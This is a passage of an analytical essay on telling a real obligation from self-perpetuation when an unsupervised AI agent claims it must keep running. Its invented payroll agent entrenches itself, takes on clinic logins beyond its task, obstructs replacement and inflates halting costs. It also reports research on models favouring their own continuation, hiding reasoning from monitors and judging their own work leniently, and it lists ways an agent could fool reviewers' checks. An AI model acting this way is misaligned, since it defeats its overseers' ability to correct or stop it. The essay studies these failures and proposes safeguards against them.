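Doctors face a version of this problem. NORCAL Group's *Immediate Dismissal of a Patient Could Lead to Abandonment Allegation*, an insurer's summary of a court case, describes a pregnant patient who sued her obstetrician's partner. The obstetrician then dismissed her as a patient, although she still needed a cerclage, a stitch that helps to prevent miscarriage. Another doctor performed it four days later, but she miscarried. She sued, arguing that the delay had caused the miscarriage. The court agreed that the obstetrician had a right to withdraw but held that he had to give her enough notice to find another doctor in time. She could not have required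 him to remain her doctor indefinitely, even though her pregnancy was at risk.

PRMS, which advises psychiatrists on legal risks, warns them not to reverse a decision to end treatment solely because the patient asks them to. It considers ending treatment during a crisis risky but possible, and it warns against abruptly dropping a suicidal patient in the hope of avoiding liability. A letter and a list of other psychiatrists may not be enough for such a patient, and the psychiatrist may have to continue treatment until the crisis has passed or someone else has taken over.

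In the invented payroll case, a host that warned everyone on day 180 could stop the monthly firms' payroll on day 185, the other firms' payroll on day 195 and the clinics' logins on day 200. If the estimated replacement times are right, nobody would go without the service. The dependants' needs therefore justify at most 20 more days of operation, even though some firms have contracts up to day 910. If a new provider charges one of those firms $40 a month more for the remaining 20 months, the firm loses $800, which money can make up for.

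On Scanlon's account, a firm to which the agent had made a promise could refuse the $800 and ask for the agreed service instead. But Principle F allows for special justification, and the missing owner and doubtful authority seem to provide it, particularly if the firm ends up no worse off.

Sometimes notice, handover and compensation all fail. Notice fails if the halt has to happen at once, or if nobody knows who the dependants are. Handover fails if no other provider can do the work, or if every replacement runs on the same faulty model. Compensation fails if nobody can pay it, or if money can't repair the loss, such as a death. For example, a clinic might be treating a patient in an emergency when someone proposes to cut off the logins. If her records exist nowhere else, a warning comes too late, no other provider can take over within the hour, and paying her family afterwards is no substitute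 for keeping her alive. Then the agent's position is like the surgeon's, and somebody should keep the logins running.

But even this supports only a small part of what the agent is asking for. The clinic needs access to its records for a few hours or days, and a host can provide that while blocking new contracts and stopping payroll. A person could also take control of the login system, which would keep the service running even if the agent were stopped. And greater harm elsewhere could outweigh a duty to one patient, for example if the agent were altering drug doses at the other clinic.

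A need with no foreseeable end is harder to deal with. Some users of a companion app might never accept a substitute, and then stopping the agent would cause them a loss that none of these remedies could prevent. But people in similar positions don't have to continue forever. A therapist whom no colleague could fully replace may still retire, although she should prepare her patients for it. If the need is for something essential, such as a clinic's only way to open its records, the lack of an alternative is a good reason for somebody to build one, not to leave the clinic dependent on software that nobody supervises.

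### When the agent created the emergency

Even in the few cases where a halt would unavoidably harm people, one objection to letting the agent use that harm as a reason to continue is that it may have created most of the dependence itself. If the original 20 firms are still on monthly terms, they account for only $20,000 of the cost of halting on day 180. The agent took on the other $460,000, about 96% of the total, after it lost contact with its owner.

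Philosophers have long discussed people who do wrong and then find that every remaining option seems wrong too. Thomas Aquinas thought that only someone already at fault could be in this position. He gave the example of a man who seeks empty praise, and who sins whether he does his duty for the sake of praise or neglects it. Aquinas denied that this was a real dilemma, because the man could give up the bad motive.

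Alan Donagan developed the distinction in *The Theory of Morality* (1977) and later work. Suppose someone makes two promises when she can keep only one. She will break a promise whatever she does, but this doesn't show that the rules of morality contradict each other, since she would never have been in this position if she had followed them from the start. The payroll agent may similarly face a conflict between stopping when asked and not abandoning the clinics. On Donagan's view, that conflict is no evidence that the rule about stopping is mistaken. It could equally show that the agent should not have taken on the clinics. Like the man who seeks praise, the agent may also have a way out, because it can help to hand the logins over.

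Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, a model for American states' criminal laws, gives a defence of necessity to people who break the law to avoid a greater harm. Under subsection 2, people who recklessly or negligently helped to bring about the emergency can't use the defence against charges for which recklessness or negligence, respectively, is enough for guilt. They can still use it against charges that require more. Suppose a driver neglects his brakes, loses control on a hill and swerves away from a crowded bus stop, killing one pedestrian. He could plead necessity to a charge of murder, but not to one of negligent homicide. New York's stricter rule limits the defence to emergencies that arise through no fault of the person claiming it.

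The legal scholar Paul Robinson argued in 1985 for judging the two acts separately. On his approach, the driver may have been right to swerve given his position, but the law should still hold him responsible for getting into it. Similarly, it might be right for the payroll agent to keep the clinics' logins running for 20 days, even if taking them on might have been wrong.

The agent can correctly reply that the patients did nothing wrong. They need their records just as much whether the clinics signed up before or after day 0, and whether the agent wanted the clinics' fees, wanted protection or had no plan. A host that cut off the logins to punish the agent would mostly punish the patients.

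However, the reply concerns what people owe the patients, and it doesn't show that the agent should be the one to decide. Suppose an unlicensed pilot takes off with passengers on board. Everyone should want him to land safely, and air traffic control should help him do it, but the emergency doesn't entitle him to fly another route or decide when he has flown enough. If creating an emergency gave an agent authority, it could gain more by creating more emergencies, and each new clinic would strengthen its case.

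### Protecting the customer without empowering the agent

Agency law already separates a customer's protection from an agent's authority. The American Law Institute distinguishes actual authority, which depends on what the principal has conveyed to the agent, from apparent authority, which depends on what third parties reasonably believe because of something the principal did. Losing actual authority doesn't immediately end apparent authority. An agent that signs a contract after losing its actual authority has no right to do so, but the contract may still bind the principal if the customer had no way of knowing that the authority had ended.

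California's *Civil Code section 2356* applies the same idea when a principal dies. The death normally ends the agent's authority, but a transaction still binds the principal's heirs if the other party acted in good faith and did not actually know of the death. Suppose the owner of the invented payroll business died on day 0 and a firm signed a two-year contract on day 100. If a court treated the software like a human agent, the firm might be able to hold the heirs to the contract. The firm's good faith would give the agent no right to continue, so the heirs could still stop it, but they would then have to provide payroll some other way or pay damages.

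This matters because software could continue without authority for a long time. Under the American Law Institute's rule, when an individual principal dies, the agent's authority ends only once the agent has notice of the death. A human bookkeeper would probably hear about it from a colleague or relative. The payroll agent may never get notice if nobody has arranged for it to receive such news, although after six months of silence it should suspect that something has happened.

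### Authority that a principal can't revoke

A principal can normally withdraw a power he has given, even if he agreed not to, although he may have to pay damages for breaking the agreement. The main exception is a power given as security, which he can't withdraw. It is the closest thing in agency law to what the payroll agent claims.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hunt v. Rousmanier* (1823). According to the Court's statement of the facts, Lewis Rousmanier borrowed $1,450 from Hunt in January 1820 and another $700 in March. As security, he gave Hunt powers of attorney to sell his interests in two ships, the *Nereus* and the *Industry*, if he failed to repay. Rousmanier died insolvent in May, having repaid only $200. When Hunt tried to sell the interests, the estate's administrators forbade it.

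Chief Justice Marshall held that Rousmanier could not have revoked the powers of attorney while he was alive, because he had given them to Hunt as security for a loan. But they ended when he died because they were not "coupled with an interest", which Marshall took to mean an interest in the ships themselves, not just in the money from selling them. Hunt had only a right to sell in Rousmanier's name, which he could not do after Rousmanier's death.

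A lender like Hunt would probably do better today, because under the American Law Institute's rules, a power given as security can survive its creator's death if the duty it secures survives too. But the person whose affairs the power affects must create it, and it must protect someone's title to property or secure a duty other than the ordinary duties between a principal and an agent. That person must also give the power when the title or duty arises, or in exchange for something.

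The payroll agent's customers can't satisfy the first condition on its behalf. A clinic can give someone power over its own records, but not irrevocable power over the owner's business, accounts or software. Signing up 100 more clinics wouldn't change that. Even if the owner authorised the agent to sign contracts for him, including contracts that grant security, the agent would be dealing with its principal for its own benefit if it used that authority to make itself irrevocable. Agency law forbids this unless the principal consents with full knowledge of the facts.

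Earning fees doesn't make an agent's authority irrevocable either. Chest of Books' *Certain Agencies Are Non-Revocable*, from an older legal textbook, points out that every agent has an interest in continuing because its pay depends on it. If that were enough, no principal could ever dismiss a paid agent. To be irrevocable, the agent's power must come with an interest in the property itself or be held as security.

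Courts are also wary of irrevocable powers that a principal did create. In 1997, Joseph Pike gave three investors an irrevocable power to vote his shares in a company. Years later, in *Hawkins v. Daniel*, the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that the power would not bind a new owner if the current owner sold most of those shares. One possible buyer had suggested $12 million to $15 million for the shares free of the power, while an offer based on the power remaining in force valued them at about $6 million. The court read the document strictly against the people who held the power, because an irrevocable power separates control of the shares from the financial consequences of using that control. The separation would be even greater if the payroll agent controlled a business whose losses fell entirely on the owner and his customers.

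An owner could properly use this kind of power to protect the clinics. When he signed their contracts, he could give them an irrevocable right to run a copy of the login software themselves if he disappeared. The American Law Institute's rules allow such a power to benefit a third person. In Britain, HMRC's *Powers of Attorney given as security* gives sample wording for a power that the person granting it can withdraw only with the consent of the person it secures. Either way, the clinics would have control and could give it up once they had another system. The power would also end when the owner had met the obligation it secured, so it couldn't keep the software running after the clinics stopped needing it.

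### An interest of the agent's own

An agent might also claim an interest in continuing for its own sake. Other people's dependence doesn't help settle whether any AI system has interests that matter morally. If the payroll agent has such an interest, it had the same interest on day 0, when it served 20 firms and no clinics, and an identical agent with no customers would have an equally good claim.

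The two claims also need different remedies. A successful handover would give the clinics everything they need, but it would not help an agent that wanted to keep running. Someone who took that wish seriously might keep the agent's software and memory intact so it could run again, or let it do other work under supervision. Neither option would require leaving the agent in charge of wages or patient records.

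## Checks that tell a real obligation from self-perpetuation

A reviewer who is told that an agent must keep running should ask, for each of its commitments, whether anybody needs the service and whether this agent should be the one to provide it. The answers can differ because an agent can have a good reason to keep serving one customer but not another. The hypothetical payroll agent's reply about unpaid wages and patients addresses only the need for the service.

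Seven checks can help distinguish a real obligation from self-perpetuation. They mostly concern what the agent has done, because self-perpetuation depends on the effect of the agent's actions, not its motive.

### Authority and need

The reviewer should first check whether a principal authorised the commitment, and whether he did so before or after the agent lost contact with him. The best evidence is a dated instruction in a record that the agent can't edit. Under the American Law Institute's test of actual authority, an instruction to run payroll on monthly terms supports the hypothetical agent's original contracts but gives little support for running a clinic's login system. Authority can lapse during a long silence, so a contract from day 3 of the owner's absence is easier to defend than one from day 170.

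An agent could wrongly pass this check by stretching a vague instruction such as "grow the business", or by writing its own approval if it has access to the owner's email. The reviewer needs something that the owner himself said or did, because the agent's assurances to customers don't count as authority. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from an American federal appeals court, says that apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent".

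She should then ask for the name of a dependent person or firm, the specific loss they would suffer, and the date the need will end. "Patients would be turned away" is too vague, but she can check "Clinic A can't open its records until its new system starts on day 200" by calling the clinic. A claim with no end date suggests self-perpetuation, although it may only mean that nobody has looked for a replacement yet.

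An agent could pass this check falsely by repeatedly postponing the date. On day 195 it might say that the new system will be ready on day 230, and on day 225 it might say day 260. The reviewer should write down the first date and ask the clinic why it changed. An agent could also create a real need before she looks, for example by persuading a clinic to dismiss the technician who ran its old system. She can therefore use this check to learn who needs help, but not whether the agent should provide it.

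### Conduct before anyone proposed a halt

An agent that serves the people who depend on it well will have told them that it may stop and offered them alternatives. The reviewer should ask them for the messages they received. A warning sent before anyone proposed a halt is a much better sign than one sent the day after.

The reviewer should also look at what the message encourages customers to do. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) counts enlisting users to argue against shutdown as resistance, and cooperating with a handover as acceptance. A message that names other payroll providers and explains how to export wage records helps firms leave, while one that gives the host's phone number and warns that staff will go unpaid encourages them to object. An agent could also bury its warning in its terms of service, so she should call a few customers and ask whether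 they knew about it.

The next check is whether the agent is becoming faster or slower to replace. This matters more than how long replacement currently takes, because some services take weeks to replace even if everyone cooperates. An agent that documents a clinic's settings and tests its exports is making itself faster to replace, while one that offers firms a discount for dismissing their payroll clerks is making itself slower to replace. An agent could pass this check falsely by keeping a few customers' records tidy for inspection, so the reviewer should choose which records to test. If a firm has become harder to move off the agent, she should also ask whether the agent or the firm prompted the change, since firms sometimes dismiss clerks to save money.

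Finally, she should list every commitment by date and mark when the agent first had reason to stop. For the invented agent, this might be day 30, if the owner usually answered within a day but had ignored several questions by then. If the agent only finished existing work after that, this would point to an obligation. A two-year contract signed with a firm on day 150 would point to self-perpetuation, even if the agent was only following an instruction to grow.

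An agent could turn new customers away and still deepen dependence by renewing contracts for longer terms or adding services for existing customers, so the list should include both. The agent could also avoid having a reason to stop by never checking whether the owner was still there. The reviewer can instead treat the agent as having a reason to stop from the date a careful human bookkeeper would have become worried.

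### Would another provider do?

A duty to get wages paid is fulfilled when the wages arrive, whoever sends them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal identity of AI agents, distinguishes an agent that wants users to be pleased from one that wants to please them itself. The first kind loses nothing if a competent provider takes over. The substitute-provider test checks whether the agent would accept another provider doing the same work.

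American sales law has a similar rule. Under the New York State Senate's *Delegation of Performance; Assignment of Rights* (2014), a party may delegate its performance unless the contract forbids this or the other party has a substantial interest in having the original party perform. The statute covers goods, so it wouldn't decide a dispute about payroll. But the second exception depends on the customer's interest, and the original provider's wish to keep the work is irrelevant to it.

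The reviewer needs a real replacement provider with a start date, because an agent can agree to a hypothetical one without giving anything up. She should write down in advance what the provider has to show, such as calculating one payday's wages correctly for five firms. Once the provider has done this, she asks the agent to hand over the data and access. Cooperation points to an obligation, while continuing to add conditions after the provider has met the agreed ones points to self-perpetuation.

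Suppose 70% of self-perpetuating agents would obstruct a capable replacement, and 10% of agents serving a real obligation would too, perhaps because they are overly cautious about data. A reviewer who initially sees a 20% chance that an agent is self-perpetuating should raise her estimate to about 64% if it obstructs the replacement and lower it to about 8% if it cooperates. Almost any agent with customers can name one who would lose something if it stopped, so its naming one should barely change her estimate.

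A model may accept one replacement much more readily than another. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave models real benchmark results and asked whether another model should replace them. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured its own successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although both had stronger results than its own. A payroll agent might similarly pass the test by handing its customers to a copy of itself, so the reviewer should choose a provider with a different principal and, if possible, a different model.

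Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite problem. It agreed to be replaced by nearly any challenger, including some with weaker results. An agent like this would pass the test, but it might hand a clinic's records to a company that couldn't manage them. To catch this, the reviewer can propose both a capable provider and an incompetent one. An agent serving the clinics should accept the capable provider and object to the other, giving a reason that she can verify. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that it isn't clear that resistance to shutdown is always undesirable, and this objection would be a good example of resistance that is desirable.

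The test is less useful when people are attached to a particular agent. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) describes users in China who disagreed about whether the remaining companion services were comparable to one that had been withdrawn. If users won't accept a substitute, the reviewer can learn something about their loss from that, but not whether the agent would accept one. She should ask the users separately, in a conversation that the agent isn't running.

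### The same cost when it counts against the agent

An agent should give the same estimate of how much harm halting it would cause, whether a high estimate would help it or hurt it. A reviewer can check this by comparing the estimate it gave when it faced a halt with the one it gave when it was trying to get more customers.

Migliarini and colleagues ran a controlled version of this comparison on 23 models. They showed each model the scores of two AI systems, one already in use and a slightly better one that might replace it, and asked which to choose. Each model faced the same 1,000 scenarios twice, once as the system in use and once as the replacement. Thirteen of the 23 models recommended their own system in both roles in more than 40% of scenarios. Models playing the system in use often cited switching costs or operational risks that the scenario had never mentioned, but dismissed the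 same costs as negligible when playing the replacement.

The models may have been arguing for the side they had been given, and Migliarini and colleagues caution that their measure doesn't reveal motives. But when models judged the two systems as outsiders, their verdicts consistently matched the ones models gave as the replacement. The most biased models often disagreed with these neutral verdicts when playing the system in use. The bias also persisted when the system in use was a known security risk, with six models reversing themselves in 31% to 78% of scenarios. Whatever the cause, a host can't assume that an agent already in place will give a fair estimate of the cost of replacing it.

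A reviewer may be able to check an agent's claim against its earlier statements, without staging an experiment. Suppose the invented payroll agent says that its two clinics would need 60 days to replace their logins, but it promised a third clinic in sales messages that it could take over from another provider in 10 days. The figures needn't match exactly, because some providers are slower than others, but a sixfold gap needs an explanation. The agent also wrote the sales messages before it had any reason to expect a review.

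An agent could pass this check by giving the same inflated figure every time, so the reviewer should also compare its estimates with the results of a planned outage or a trial switch. The agent might also become more consistent when it recognises a test. When Migliarini and colleagues told one reasoning model that it was in an evaluation, its rate of reversals fell from 33% to 20%, but its results varied so much between runs that the fall may be due to chance.

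The substitute-provider test and this comparison discriminate better than the other checks because they separate the dependants' interests from the agent's. An agent that names a patient in danger helps both the patient and its own case for staying on, whatever its motive. Handing the patient's records to a competent rival or admitting that the clinic could leave in 20 days helps only the patient.

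### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

Researchers can train a model to give good reasons for keeping it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained to argue against shutdown by citing concrete losses, such as accumulated context, working relationships and unfinished work. A judge scored them from 1 to 10 across 36 scenarios. One conversation scored 8 because the model clearly argued for its own preservation, although it neither refused to comply nor deceived anyone. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) also describes an assistant that opposes its replacement by citing transition risks, sunk costs or irreplaceable capabilities. Any of these reasons might be true of a payroll agent, so the reviewer should check the facts and not treat the agent's argument as further evidence.

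Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. This text would be very useful if it reliably recorded why an agent signed a contract. Anthropic says in its published guidance for Claude that it wants the model's visible reasoning to reflect the reasoning that drives its behaviour, but models often fall short of this aim. In research that *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews, models that had been pushed towards a wrong answer wrote detailed justifications for it and almost never mentioned the push.

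Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, detected this kind of rationalisation without relying on the text. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions and trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. A classifier that ran before the model wrote anything predicted rationalisation as well as an AI monitor that read the whole chain of thought, and one that ran afterwards did better than the monitor. But a host that only rents a model usually can't see its internal activity.

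Even with a readable chain of thought, a monitor can miss errors. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a panel of AI judges on other models' analyses of security flaws in code. The judges saw the code, the written reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. On one model's analyses, their verdicts matched human labels 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. Across three models, they caught only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. A reviewer who asks another model whether the payroll agent's reasoning looks sound may therefore not learn much.

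This evidence may become weaker as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, says the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes a passage from the model's system card saying that the company's standard tests also showed the decline. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to break safety restrictions overall, so an innocent-looking record could reflect either better behaviour or better concealment.

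Reading an agent's reasoning is still worth the effort. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites a 2026 evaluation which found that most current frontier models are fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. An incriminating remark is much stronger evidence of self-perpetuation than its absence is evidence against it. Suppose that 40% of self-perpetuating agents would write something like "the clinics will make them reluctant to stop me", and that 1% of other agents would. A reviewer who thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent is self-perpetuating should raise her estimate to 91% if she finds the remark and lower it to 13% if she doesn't. If the model is less monitorable, and only 10% of self-perpetuating agents would leave the remark, finding nothing should lower her estimate only to about 19%.

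### Who should apply the checks

The agent can't be the judge of its own claim, even if it is trying to be fair. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 models and found that they tend to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as something they have just done. In one test, a model judging its own code in a fresh conversation rated working code above faulty code about 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when it rated the code in the same response in which it wrote it. In another test, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted in the files. Giving models more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias.

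Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. The bias came mainly from judging the action in the same conversation where it took place. Asking the payroll agent about the clinics' contract in the session where it signed the clinics up would therefore be the worst way to review it.

A different AI may also be biased. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication of the study in which models protected other models from shutdown, confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. The models evaluated peers more favourably when they had a good working history with them, and they protected human employees about as much as AI systems. So an AI reviewer that has worked with the payroll agent might be lenient towards it even without any special loyalty to other AIs.

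Demanding stronger evidence from the agent doesn't solve the problem, because a system that can obscure evidence may also be able to meet a high standard. Perez makes this point about Anthropic's safety policy, which calls for very high evidentiary standards because AI systems might obscure evidence.

A person should decide whether the obligation is real, preferably one who neither earns fees from the agent nor depends on it. She should still ask the agent for information, since perhaps no one else knows which doctor is on duty or which wages have gone out. She can then confirm its answers with the clinics and the bank.

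### Three verdicts

Suppose a reviewer applies the checks to the invented payroll agent on day 180 and finds the following:

| Check | 20 original firms | 40 two-year contracts | Clinics' logins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Owner approved them before day 0 | Agent signed them after day 0 | Agent took them on after day 0, outside its task |
| Need | Payroll, for 5 days | Payroll, for 15 days | Access to records, for 20 days |
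| Warning and alternatives | None | None | None |
| Replacement time | Unchanged | Longer than on monthly terms | Longer, as clinics gave up their old system |
| Commitments after reason to stop | None | Most of them | Both clinics |
| Another provider | Agent cooperates | Agent asks to wait until the contracts expire | Agent keeps adding conditions |
| Halting cost | Consistent | Consistent | 60 days to leave, but 10 in a sales message |

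The 20 original firms have a real claim to continued service. The owner chose to serve them, and the agent is willing to let another provider take over. But the agent should have warned them, and after six months of silence its authority to serve even these firms is doubtful. The reviewer should let it run their payroll only for the five days they need to switch.

The 40 firms with two-year contracts also need to pay their staff, and they need 15 days to switch just as much as the other firms need five. But the agent has no good claim to serve them until day 910. The owner had approved only monthly terms, and the agent signed most of these contracts after a careful bookkeeper would have stopped. The owner can settle any claim the firms have against him for the rest of the term with money, without keeping the agent running. The few contracts signed in the first days of his silence are more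 excusable, but those firms can also switch in 15 days.

The clinics have the strongest need because doctors have to open patients' records tomorrow morning. The agent has the weakest claim to be the one meeting that need, since nobody authorised it to run logins, it obstructed a capable replacement, and its estimates contradict each other. A person whom both the clinics and the host accept should therefore take over administrator access, keep the logins running for about 20 days, and end the arrangement early if the replacement is ready sooner. The agent may have created this need itself, but that gives it no authority over how or when the arrangement ends.

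### Which mistake to risk

Even a careful reviewer will sometimes cut off people with a real claim or preserve an agent that manufactured one. She will probably find out about the first mistake much sooner, because the employees of a firm she wrongly cuts off will complain by the next payday. When she wrongly preserves an agent, everyone keeps getting paid and nobody has a reason to complain, so the mistake could last for years and become harder to correct.

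When the harm is reversible, the reviewer should therefore risk cutting people off. Suppose she gives one of the invented monthly firms five days' notice, and it turns out to need eight. It loses about $600, which someone can repay. Keeping the agent in place to avoid that loss would leave unsupervised software with access to the firm's money. But late wages may do irreversible harm to an employee who needs them to buy insulin, so the reviewer should arrange emergency payments before stopping the payroll.

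When ending the service could cause irreversible harm, such as a patient receiving the wrong drug, she should risk keeping it running too long. If a clinic says it needs 30 days and she suspects 20 would be enough, she should normally allow the 30. If 20 would have been enough, the result is 10 extra days of supervised logins. She should extend only the service that protects the patient, and only until a fixed date.

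Sometimes stopping the agent and leaving it running could both cause irreversible harm. For example, the agent might be altering drug doses in the same records that doctors need to read. The reviewer should try to keep the records readable while removing the agent's ability to change them. If she can't do both, she has to compare how many people each choice endangers and how soon, and there is no general rule for deciding.

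An agent might try to exploit this caution by taking on more roles in which a halt could kill someone. It would gain little if the reviewer protected only the service, because each new clinic would be another system the agent had to hand over to someone else.

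## Limiting how much dependence an agent may create

When a clinic first asks the invented payroll agent to run its logins, the agent can refuse and nobody loses anything, because the clinic still has its old system. Once the clinic has given up that system, stopping the agent without notice costs the clinic $100,000. Limiting dependence in advance is therefore much cheaper than undoing it. The operator, the person or company that sets up and runs the agent, should set these limits, starting with the work the agent may never take on.

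### Roles the agent may not take

An agent that nobody supervises closely should not be the sole provider of a health, payment or identity service. A provider is "sole" if the customer could not switch on an alternative within a day. This rule would have kept the invented agent from taking over the clinics' logins, which account for $200,000 of the $480,000 that a halt would cost on day 180. The agent could still have run payroll for firms able to pay their staff directly through their own banks, or a second login system for a clinic alongside one that a person controlled.

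The rule costs clinics money because they have to pay for two login systems, and a clinic that can't afford both may have to turn down the better one. Without the rule, though, clinics could come to depend on an agent so heavily that nobody would dare to switch it off.

The rule will probably fail gradually. A clinic might adopt the agent as a second system, find it more convenient and cancel the first. The agent would then be the sole provider even though nobody had signed a contract making it so, just as Google's test servers became critical even though nobody had decided they should. An operator could check for this by asking each clinic to work from its other system for an hour every quarter. If a clinic can't, the agent has become its sole provider, and the operator should help the clinic restore an alternative.

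### Commitments no longer than the contact interval

An agent should not make commitments that last longer than the contact interval, the time between its owner's required confirmations. If the owner had to confirm every 30 days, the hypothetical agent could offer monthly contracts, but the owner would have to sign any two-year contract himself.

An operator has to decide when the 30 days begin. Suppose the owner last confirmed on day 0 and a firm wants to sign on day 25. If every commitment must end by the end of the interval, the firm can get a contract of at most five days, which is hardly useful. If each contract may run for 30 days from signing, a firm that signs on day 30 has a claim until day 60. Most operators would probably choose the second rule and accept that some obligations continue for up to 30 days after contact has lapsed.

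In the invented case, this rule would have lowered the halting cost by $80,000, assuming that the 40 firms with two-year contracts could have switched in five days, as the others can, if they had been on monthly terms. It would also have removed any argument that the agent must run until day 910. The operator gives up the extra revenue from long contracts, and firms lose a guaranteed price.

A monthly contract that renews automatically can create just as much dependence as a long one. A clinic that could legally leave at the end of any month would still need 20 days to replace its logins.

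### A freeze that starts by itself

A growth freeze should begin automatically when contact lapses. Kolt argues that monitoring and enforcement may not work well against agents that operate at unprecedented speed and scale. For example, a payroll agent might sign up 100 firms in an afternoon, before anyone had read the alert.

Expiring credentials can start a freeze automatically. Jim Sherlock, who leads AI and cybersecurity research at ProCircular, recommends them in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". He also favours permissions for specific tasks, and an operator could combine the two. One credential would let the payroll agent sign contracts and request new access, and would expire 30 days after the owner's last confirmation. Another would let it pay wages for existing customers, and would expire after 60 days, when the last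 monthly contract ends. If the owner disappeared, growth would stop on day 30 but wages would go out for another month, leaving time to arrange a handover. In the invented case, both clinics and most of the two-year contracts arrived after day 30, so the freeze would have prevented them.

The main drawback is false alarms. An owner who spends six weeks in hospital would lose new business, but could avoid this by naming a deputy who can also confirm. That seems safer than lengthening the interval between confirmations, which would give an agent more time to grow when contact really had been lost.

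An agent could avoid the freeze by confirming in the owner's name. The café agent Mona wrote to officials under its colleagues' names even after someone told it to stop, so an email shouldn't count as confirmation. A physical security key that the owner has to touch would be much harder to fake. An agent that could predict the freeze might also rush to sign as many firms as possible on day 29. And the owner might touch the key every month without checking on the agent, which would show that he was alive but not that he approved of what it was doing.

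### Making it easy to leave

The operator's contracts should let either side leave and let the operator transfer the customer to another provider. If customers agree to a transfer when they sign, the operator doesn't have to ask 200 firms for permission in an emergency. Some firms will want a lower price in return, and a firm that dislikes the new provider should be able to leave at once. The right to transfer customers is useful only if another provider has agreed to take them and can read their records.

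The operator can repeat the auditor's export test every month on five firms chosen at random. If 10% of the exports are unusable, one test would miss the problem about 59% of the time, but a year of monthly tests would almost certainly find it. The test should also check for permission to send money from each firm's bank, since a provider can't pay anyone without it, even with perfect wage records. The main drawback is that a second company holds people's wage data and could leak it.

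A handover also costs money, and an agent with a missing owner may have nobody to pay for it. Suppose a person could supervise payroll for 50 monthly firms for $550 a day. A reserve of $2,750 would keep wages going out for the five days the firms need to switch, and save them from losing $50,000. If the agent had to stop immediately, compensating the firms in full would cost $50,000. That is 10 months' revenue from all 50 firms at a fee of $100 a month each, so an operator would probably set aside enough for an orderly handover and insure against the rest.

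The agent must not be able to spend the reserve. Mona used up about three quarters of its café's budget within weeks of opening, mostly for ordinary reasons, and it could easily have spent a reserve the same way.

### A ceiling on the total

Even with all these limits, an agent could build up a lot of dependence by serving enough ordinary customers. A ceiling on the total halting cost without notice prevents this. With a ceiling of $50,000, the invented agent could serve the following, if it served only one kind of customer:

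| Customer | Cost of a halt without notice | Number allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Firm on monthly terms | $1,000 ($200 a day for 5 days) | 50 |
| Firm on a two-year contract | $3,000 ($200 a day for 15 days) | 16 |
| Clinic (logins) | $100,000 ($5,000 a day for 20 days) | None |

Monthly and two-year contracts can also be mixed. The original 20 firms use $20,000, which leaves room for 30 more monthly firms or 10 on two-year contracts.

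An operator can set the ceiling by choosing the probability of harm at which a host should be able to stop the agent, then solving p* = C/H for C. If a harmful agent would do $2 million of damage, a ceiling of $50,000 makes a halt worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 2.5%. A host that wanted to act at 1% would need a ceiling of $20,000, which would limit the agent to its first 20 monthly firms.

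It is important to assume that the agent is stopped without notice. With 10 days' notice, a firm that pays wages monthly would lose nothing, so the agent could take on any number of such firms without approaching the ceiling. If a host then discovered that wages were going to the wrong accounts and had to stop the agent the same day, thousands of firms might be left without payroll.

A ceiling on cost is better than a limit on the number of customers, which would count a clinic the same as a small shop. It also gives the operator a reason to make the agent easier to replace. If firms on two-year contracts could switch in nine days instead of 15, each would count for $1,800 toward the ceiling, and the agent could serve 27 of them.

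The halting cost can rise above the ceiling without a new contract, for example when a customer doubles its staff or dismisses its payroll clerk. The operator should therefore recalculate the total every month, using figures from customers rather than the agent. If the total exceeds the ceiling, the operator should freeze the agent's growth and move some customers elsewhere, since an immediate halt would cause the loss that the ceiling is meant to prevent. A ceiling in dollars doesn't measure loss of life, so it can't replace the ban on agents being the sole provider of health services.

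### Obligations on someone who will still be there

Some commitments have to last longer than any sensible interval between an owner's check-ins with an agent. A shop, for example, needs a lease longer than 30 days and staff whose wages don't depend on the owner checking in on time. An operator can place such obligations on a company that will continue to exist if the agent stops.

Andon Labs limits how much staff depend on its agent, Luna, at Andon Market, its San Francisco shop. Luna chose and manages the staff, but Andon Labs formally employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", the company wrote in a statement quoted by blooloop's *Andon Market*. If someone switched Luna off, Andon Labs would still owe the staff their wages. Petersson, one of the founders, talks of having no human "decision-makers", according to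 Fortune (2026), but a human organisation still bears the obligations. SFist reports that he and his colleagues helped with permits, and that the company steps in when needed.

Workers with guaranteed pay can still lose their jobs. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* reports that when Andon Labs asked Luna to review an employee who was often late, Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance. Human involvement may have made the outcome harsher for the employee.

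Andon Labs doesn't expect its guarantee to last. Its statement continues with "For now", and blooloop quotes its prediction that humans won't be able to stay in the loop and that such guarantees will become "intractable". But a company can guarantee wages without keeping a human in the loop for every decision. Large employers already owe people their wages without checking each decision their managers make. It would be reckless, though, to guarantee whatever an unsupervised agent might promise, so the company should limit how many people the agent can hire and for how long.

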